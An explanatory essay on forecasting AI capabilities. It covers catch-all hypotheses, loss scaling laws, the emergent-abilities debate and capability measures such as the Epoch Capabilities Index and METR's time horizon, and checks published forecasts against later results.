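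The standard remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2016 lists the kinds of advance that might look most important at the end of 2020: games, speech and translation, and robotics. She then checks five similar older lists and finds that one left out what turned out to be the most important advance. So she reserves 20% for "an important ability not on this list" and scales down the other probabilities to make room. In 2019 she reads about GPT-2 and adds a possibility she hadn't thought of.

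| Most important advance by the end of 2020 (invented numbers) | 2016, no reserve | 2016, with reserve | 2019, after reading about GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Speech and translation | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| Robotics | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| One text program that does many tasks from its prompt | not listed | not listed | 12% |
| An important ability not on this list | 0% | 20% | 8% |

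The new possibility's 12% comes from the reserve, so the other rows can stay the same. Without a reserve, she would have had to lower all of them.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø worked out a general rule for such cases in *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013). Ordinary updating removes possibilities as evidence rules them out, whereas here the set of possibilities grows. Their rule is that the new possibility shouldn't change the relative probabilities of the old ones. For any two old possibilities *A* and *B*,

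P_new(*A*) / P_new(*B*) = P_old(*A*) / P_old(*B*).

In the table, games stay two and a half times as likely as robotics. A forecaster with no reserve who gave the text program 12% would multiply the other three probabilities by 0.88, getting 44%, 26.4% and 17.6%, which again keeps the ratios the same. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability a new option should get, so the forecaster has to choose the 12% some other way.

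The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the ratios should always stay fixed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), they describe someone whose partner claims to be working late. The person sees the partner going into their best friend's house and suspects an affair. Another friend then suggests a possibility the person hadn't considered, that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely relative to the partner and the best friend just being good friends, so the ratio between the two old possibilities changes.

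The same thing could happen in the AI example. Once the forecaster realises that a program can learn a lot from ordinary web text, she should probably become more hopeful about translation than about robotics, because there is no comparable supply of free data on how to fold laundry. The ratio of 24 to 16 ought to rise. A defender of the rule could first add the new possibility with the ratios fixed, then treat what she learned about web text as ordinary evidence. The rule would still hold, but most of the useful thinking would happen in the second step, where the rule doesn't help.

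A reserve is also hard to update. Imagine that in 2017, before she has heard of any text program, the forecaster learns that AI companies are spending far more on computing. She thinks this news had a 50% chance if any of her three listed advances was on its way. How likely was it if the answer is "something else"? Call that probability *L*. By Bayes' theorem, the reserve becomes

0.2*L* / (0.2*L* + 0.8 × 0.5).

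The reserve falls to 9% if *L* is 0.2 and rises to 31% if *L* is 0.9. She has little basis for choosing between these values, because "something else" isn't a theory and doesn't predict anything in particular. She might do better to revise the reserve only when she has more old lists to check.

Despite these problems, a rough reserve is better than none if surprises are at all common. Someone who leaves out the last row in effect gives it a probability of zero. If an important unlisted ability turns up, that person's Brier score on the question is 1, while a 20% reserve scores 0.64. If none turns up, the scores are 0 and 0.04. The reserve gives the better expected score whenever the real chance of a surprise exceeds 10%.

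But to get that score, someone has to decide whether an important unlisted ability has appeared. A judge at the end of 2020 would have known about GPT-3, but many readers found it disappointing. The judge might well have agreed with them and ruled that nothing important was missing from the list. A judge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, would almost certainly have ruled the other way.

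## How smooth training trends produce abrupt skills

By early 2020, people who expected scale to produce general ability had a formula that forecast well how accurately a larger model would predict text. But the formula gave a single number for the whole model, and models with different skills could have the same number. Even a forecaster who trusted the formula completely could not have worked out from it what GPT-3 would be able to do.

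### The formula for loss

The best-known version of the scaling law comes from DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. The other symbols are constants, which the team estimated as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Computation has no separate term because *N* and *D* already determine it. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

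Two of the GPT-3 models, one with 13 billion weights and one with 175 billion, both trained on 300 billion tokens. For the smaller model, the second term is 406.4/(13 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.148 and the third is 410.7/(300 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 0.251, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.148 + 0.251 = 2.09. For the larger model, the second term shrinks to 0.061 and the loss is 2.00. The larger model has 13 times as many weights, but its loss is only about 4% lower. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token (*e* raised to minus the loss) rises from 12.4% to 13.5%.

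These figures are rough for GPT-3 because the constants describe DeepMind's models and text. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI found errors in the fit and published different constants for the same formula.

Developers can use a formula like this to plan. It shows that having too little training text raised GPT-3's loss much more than being too small did. DeepMind's 280-billion-weight model Gopher had the same imbalance, so Hoffmann's team used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94, against 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam questions, against Gopher's 60%, but the team could not have predicted that particular gain from the formula.

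### One average, many skills

Ganguli and colleagues use three-digit addition in GPT-3 to show how differently loss and a single skill can behave. The losses here come from DeepMind's formula, and the first row uses the largest GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion weights.

| Weights | Loss from the formula | Three-digit sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 2.19 | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 2.09 | 8% |
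| 175 billion | 2.00 | 80% |

A model can gain a skill abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it almost 100%. Its loss on each of those tokens falls by about 4.6, so its average loss falls by only 0.0000046. That change is too small to notice in a loss of about 2. Nor could anyone use a forecast of the average to work out which small part of it would improve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the conditions on a given day.

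On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, while the full model scored 60%. A series of Google models that write programs improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold. When the size then doubled, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a smooth trend in loss might consist of many small jumps. In their model, a network learns separate small skills one at a time, starting with the one it needs most often, and the *k*th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α). After the network has learned *n* skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, which has the same shape as the terms in the scaling law. The researchers built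 artificial tasks on which networks behaved like this. Their evidence from real language models is weaker, but they found some tokens on which loss dropped suddenly. If they are right, the loss curve would look the same whether the next skill was addition or rhyming.

A forecaster also can't extend a trend in a skill that nobody has tested. Ganguli and colleagues tried using language models to recommend things to people, which developers normally leave to specialised systems. The models needed very little extra information, and larger ones did better, but nobody would have known this without running the experiment. The researchers also had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers oppose using language models for this, and chose the task to show how a harmful ability could develop unnoticed.

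### Are the jumps real?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. By their definition, extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict an emergent ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that its design was to blame because it reads text in only one direction. But Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights and also reads in one direction, later scored well above chance, so a larger model was enough without changing that part of the design.

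Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that researchers often create the jumps by using all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a correct answer has *L* tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*.

| Accuracy per token (*p*) | Answer of 1 token | Answer of 4 tokens | Answer of 10 tokens |
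|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.8% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A model's per-token accuracy could rise steadily from 30% to 70% while its score on ten-token answers stayed near zero. A further rise to 90% would then increase that score sharply enough to look like a breakthrough.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models. When they counted the wrong tokens in each arithmetic answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the right option gets the highest probability. On some multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. By choosing strict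 enough scoring rules, they also produced jumps in image-processing networks, which were not known for emergent abilities.

The need to get every token right explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not the best-known one, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition. GPT-3 often treats a three-digit number as a single token, so the answer may be only one or two tokens long. With two tokens, those scores correspond to a per-token accuracy *p* of 28% and 89%, which is still a large rise. The gap in model sizes may matter more. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so accuracy could have risen gradually across that range without anyone seeing it.

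Other researchers have found sharp changes even with smooth scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On several tests, the models did no better than guessing until their loss on the team's own text fell below about 2.2, and then they improved. The pattern remained with the Brier score, which is a smooth measure. This contradicts a simple version of the mirage argument, although a threshold only helps a forecaster who learns it before the model reaches it.

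In-context learning may develop suddenly during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well the model uses earlier text. In all but the simplest networks, this gap widened from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because the measure is a difference between two losses. But the result is about change within one training run, while the main dispute is about model size.

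Another reply, from Wei, is that in practice people usually need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the jump in correct answers is real even if the underlying progress was gradual.

### What stays hard to predict

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, forecasters should choose a smooth measure, follow it in small models and work out when the strict score will rise. A later paper by Schaeffer and a larger team, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), found that this is still difficult partly because multiple-choice scores depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer, as well as the right one.

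Suppose a model gives the right option on a four-choice question a probability of 30%. It answers correctly if the other options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrongly if they get 40%, 20% and 10%. A forecaster who predicted the 30% perfectly would still have to predict how the other 70% would be divided. That division changes less regularly with scale than the loss does.

So under the mirage argument, some skills become more predictable, but none become easy to predict. The argument also depends on someone having already chosen the task and written down the correct answers.

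### Predicting a named skill from weaker models

Extrapolating a trend can produce badly wrong forecasts. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated in 2021 that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on the MATH benchmark if accuracy kept rising with model size at the same rate. Minerva beat that score the next year with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. The extrapolation left out the effects of Minerva's extra mathematical training and of generating many answers to each problem and taking the most common one.

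Predictions work better when a developer keeps the training method the same. While still training GPT-4, OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the predictions were close for most groups of problems, although OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report also describes Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its result. Larger models had been getting worse at it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

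In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues used small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion weights. Training all the small models took about 1% as much computation as training the larger ones. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests and off by an average of 6.9 points on four other tests. Errors tended to be larger on tests where scores varied more during training.

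When small models show no sign of a skill, forecasters have no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Training on examples of a task can bring out the skill in models that would otherwise be too weak to show it, and more examples bring it out in still weaker models. The researchers used this pattern to estimate how capable a model must be to do the task without the extra training. In some cases, they correctly predicted the skill in models trained with up to four times more computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold each year, so this would give forecasters roughly a year's warning.

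Outsiders can't usually train their own series of models. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models instead. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that each model family turned computation into ability at its own rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking ability to the score on a harder task:

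score = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bS*))

Steady progress in a model's general ability can look sudden on a particular task. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* treats a task score as a logistic function of *a* + *bS*, where *S* is the model's general ability and *a* and *b* are constants for the task. If *a* + *bS* rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0 and 2, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50% and 88%. The paper predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models, and estimated how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

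*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) predicted in February 2025 that the best system would solve 87% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, about six points lower. The paper had warned that its method might be too pessimistic because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer. Respondents to AI Digest's survey did about as well without a model of this kind, with a median forecast of 88%.

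These successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data on how test scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores jumped, fell, varied too much or followed no clear trend. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. A forecaster who picks a new test therefore can't assume its scores will follow a predictable curve.

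### When the loss trend changed pace

Even the smooth trend in loss became less reliable in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published in November. Loss falls by 0.022 a year in the first line, which begins in 2022, and by 0.156 a year in the second, which begins in February 2026. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

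The scaling law may still hold. It relates loss to model size and the amount of training text, while OpenAI's chart shows loss by date, and a company can bring loss down faster by using more computation or better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see the same chart with computation in place of dates. Without that version, it is hard to know how much of the change a scaling law could have predicted.

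gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then released the results of its accumulated research in a few months. On this view, the steep line is mostly catching up, and extending it for years would be a mistake. There is some support for this in Anthropic's data, which Techkoll also reports. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 as well, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

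Measurement could also account for some of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used a small sample of text and its models split text into tokens differently. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Another worry is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers have been emphasising in training.

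### The same loss with different abilities

Loss also doesn't reflect much of what developers do after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, they let a model attempt tasks and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, worked on the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

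oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the models in his article with their scores on a capability index, a single number for overall ability.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in this table, meaning it predicts text best, but it scores 12 points lower than o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

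The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when loss fell much faster but two capability indexes showed no matching change. In an early research note described by Techkoll, METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models can also get better at using a long answer to work through a problem, which can raise test scores without reducing loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and more through lower loss afterwards.

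Loss still provides a lot of information about capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using only loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their capability index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of improvement among the best public models. Measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's choice of test material. But Ivanov fitted the formula to existing models, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well it would predict the next one. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the strongest private models.

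Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would assign a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so one such token in a test text would make its loss infinite.

### Why these methods need a test

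To predict a skill from weaker models, someone has to choose problems, decide which answers are right and test several models on the problems. The best methods can then predict the skill perhaps a year ahead, usually to within a few percentage points when they work. They could have helped a forecaster in 2019 predict how well later models would do arithmetic or translate.

In-context learning was measurable too. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes by the end of that year, so a researcher could have given each a few artificial tasks, with and without examples in the prompt, and compared the results. The trend might have been misleading, since examples made the smallest GPT-3 model worse at predicting the last word of a passage. But the scaling law gave researchers no reason to run the comparison.

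*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability the models gave the correct next token in OpenAI's test code therefore rose only from 40% to 47%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

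Pachocki now expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%. Others can check whether OpenAI's models reach that loss, but a forecaster who wants to predict what the models will be able to do at that point still has to choose which skills to test.

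## Measuring general ability without naming a task

A forecaster can avoid choosing particular skills by asking about a measure that covers many of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, METR's task time horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, and the Remote Labor Index counts the freelance projects that AI agents can complete. People have published dated forecasts of the Epoch index and the time horizon, so we can check whether these were more accurate than the forecasts about StarCraft and history essays.

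### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average of scores would be misleading, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI borrowed its solution from educational testing, which has the same problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory gives every student an ability and every exam a difficulty, and estimates both from the marks.

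For a model with ability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D*, the formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last row below applies the same formula to a much stronger model.

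| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |

Suppose one model's only score is 59% on WeirdML, and another's only score is 72% on ARC-AGI. The formula gives both the same ability, 150. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to rate a model, since it's hard to tell from a score near 0% or 100% how weak or strong a model is.

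Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so the gap between them doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI can extend it by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

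### Task length as a measure of ability

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and works out how an agent's success depends on the time people needed. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task set METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks.

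The curve that METR (2026) fits for each model is equivalent to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with *h* = 8 hours and β = 1. It has a 50% chance on an eight-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task. On a two-hour task its chance is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80%, so its 80% horizon is two hours. With β = 2 the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be four hours. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

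METR fits the same kind of curve as Epoch AI, but uses the logarithm of the time a task takes people in place of benchmark difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from how well AI models do, whereas METR measures it by timing people, so the horizon is in familiar units such as minutes and hours.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. An agent usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third. The people METR times are new to the task, so they are closer to freelancers than to employees who know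 the project.

The estimates are very uncertain for the strongest models. In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly.

The shape of the curve causes odd results too. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow. METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

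The horizon's growth rate seems more reliable than its level. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) got the same doubling time with a larger set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may have used stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias the check couldn't cover.

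Equal growth in time horizons may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

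### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that somebody has already paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept each result as at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass. Despite its name, the index is a single benchmark rather than a statistical index like Epoch AI's, but its projects are more varied than METR's and a computer doesn't mark them.

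The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Published forecasts of this index are hard to find. A forecaster in October 2025 would have had no trend to extend, because every agent scored close to zero. Todd's point about doublings applies here because the score doubled about four times in 13 months. A forecast of a few percentage points a year would have been far too low.

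### How forecasts of these measures turned out

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of the year. She revised one of them in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Between 20 April and 11 May, the LEAP panel answered a question about the 80% horizon.

| Measure | Forecaster | Record at the time | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
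|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Cotra, January | 154 | 169 | 174 |
| 50% horizon | Cotra, January | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | about a work week |
| 50% horizon | Cotra, March | about 12 hours | over 100 hours | about a work week |
| 80% horizon | LEAP experts | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 h 6 min by 8 May |
| 80% horizon | LEAP superforecasters | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 h 6 min by 8 May |
| 80% horizon | LEAP public sample | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 3 h 6 min by 8 May |

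Cotra forecast that the ECI record would keep rising at its recent rate of 15.5 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 169, and Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had reached 174. So the record rose by about 20 points instead of the forecast 15. The comparison is slightly rough, because Epoch AI refits the index as new data arrive and has added benchmarks since January.

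A forecast of the index also implies scores on the benchmarks in it. Cotra calculated that an index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, but guessed 80% because progress might slow near the top of the scale. The record was 94% by September. Her guess was much closer than Todd's, which he had made several months earlier.

The time horizon was harder to forecast. Cotra's January range was 15 hours at the 20th percentile to about 40 at the 80th. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for November, measured on a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take people about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Cotra's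 January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her March guess now looks too high. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so her forecasts and the result don't use quite the same measure.

AI came close to LEAP's year-end forecasts within weeks. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians.

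A rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Progress had recently been faster. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would become about 5.6 by the end of December. Todd predicted six hours, and in late October still thought this was on track.

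The panel's longer forecast was more cautious still. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from the Mythos result in May to reach eight hours by early 2027.

Other forecasts of the horizon were too high. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A reader noted that the faster line in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, showed four hours by the end of 2025, but the record was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026.

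This record is small and includes only one ECI forecast, made by one person. But it suggests that an index is easier to forecast than its parts, which makes sense because the errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel. The time horizon has not shown the same advantage. Forecasters had a well-known trend to work from but disagreed about which part of it to extend, and a small difference in doubling time becomes a large difference in hours within a year.

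### Gaps inherited from benchmarks

An index built from benchmarks can't reflect abilities that the benchmarks don't test. For example, almost half the metrics in an index built from the EFF's 2017 notebook would have been games, which GPT-3 couldn't play. In-context learning would have affected the index only through whichever language tests researchers ran.

Most problems in today's benchmarks have answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmarks therefore exaggerate how much AI can do in real jobs. Naam used ECI scores to extrapolate 80% horizons for models at OpenAI and Google, then compared them with horizons from data on the companies' own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

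Some of that gap may come from the method. Critics have questioned whether the ECI is a good basis for such extrapolations, and whether some of the companies' tasks were possible. If a fifth of the tasks had no solution, even a perfect agent could score no higher than 80%.

A large gap remains without the extrapolation or the 80% threshold. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is 10 to 20 times longer than those tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

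Researchers can add tasks of the missing kind, and METR has started to do so. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks like these to fit a trend.

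The growth rate of horizons might carry over to other kinds of work even if their level doesn't. In earlier studies of several fields, METR found that horizons differed greatly by field but rose exponentially in each. If the growth rate does carry over, a forecaster could use it to predict how fast AI will improve at a job, but would have to measure separately how well AI does the job now.

### What a higher number means

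A forecaster who knew in January that the ECI record would reach 174 by November could have used the formula to calculate expected scores on every benchmark in the index. The formula would not have helped predict whether AI would be able to plan a wedding or prove the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had estimated the difficulty of either task on the ECI scale.

The same rise can also matter much more for some work than for other work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are five points apart on the ECI. An ECI rise from 169 to 174 should increase a model's WeirdML score from 87% to 91%, but on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra.

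An index can still be useful as a warning. Someone following it would have noticed the gains from reinforcement learning that loss didn't reflect. They would then have had a reason to test for new skills, though the index wouldn't have shown which ones to test.

Human working time seems to give a clearer idea of what a model can do, but Cotra doubts that this will last. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, unlike an hour of debugging, which nobody can usefully split among ten people. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might complete a project of almost any size by dividing it up. The difference between a 100-hour and a 1,000-hour horizon would then mean little. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

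### Weak spots behind a high average

A model with a high overall score can fail at things that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested for this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 easy questions built from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

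Part of this drop could be ordinary unreliability. A model that makes random errors 3% of the time has an 86% chance of getting five answers in a row right. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them, and letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide its worst performance.

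Single numbers also hide differences in the other direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can have a low ECI score and still be very capable in its own field. Separate scores for vision, mathematics and other skills would show both kinds of difference, but somebody would have to choose the skills, and a general measure was supposed to avoid that choice.

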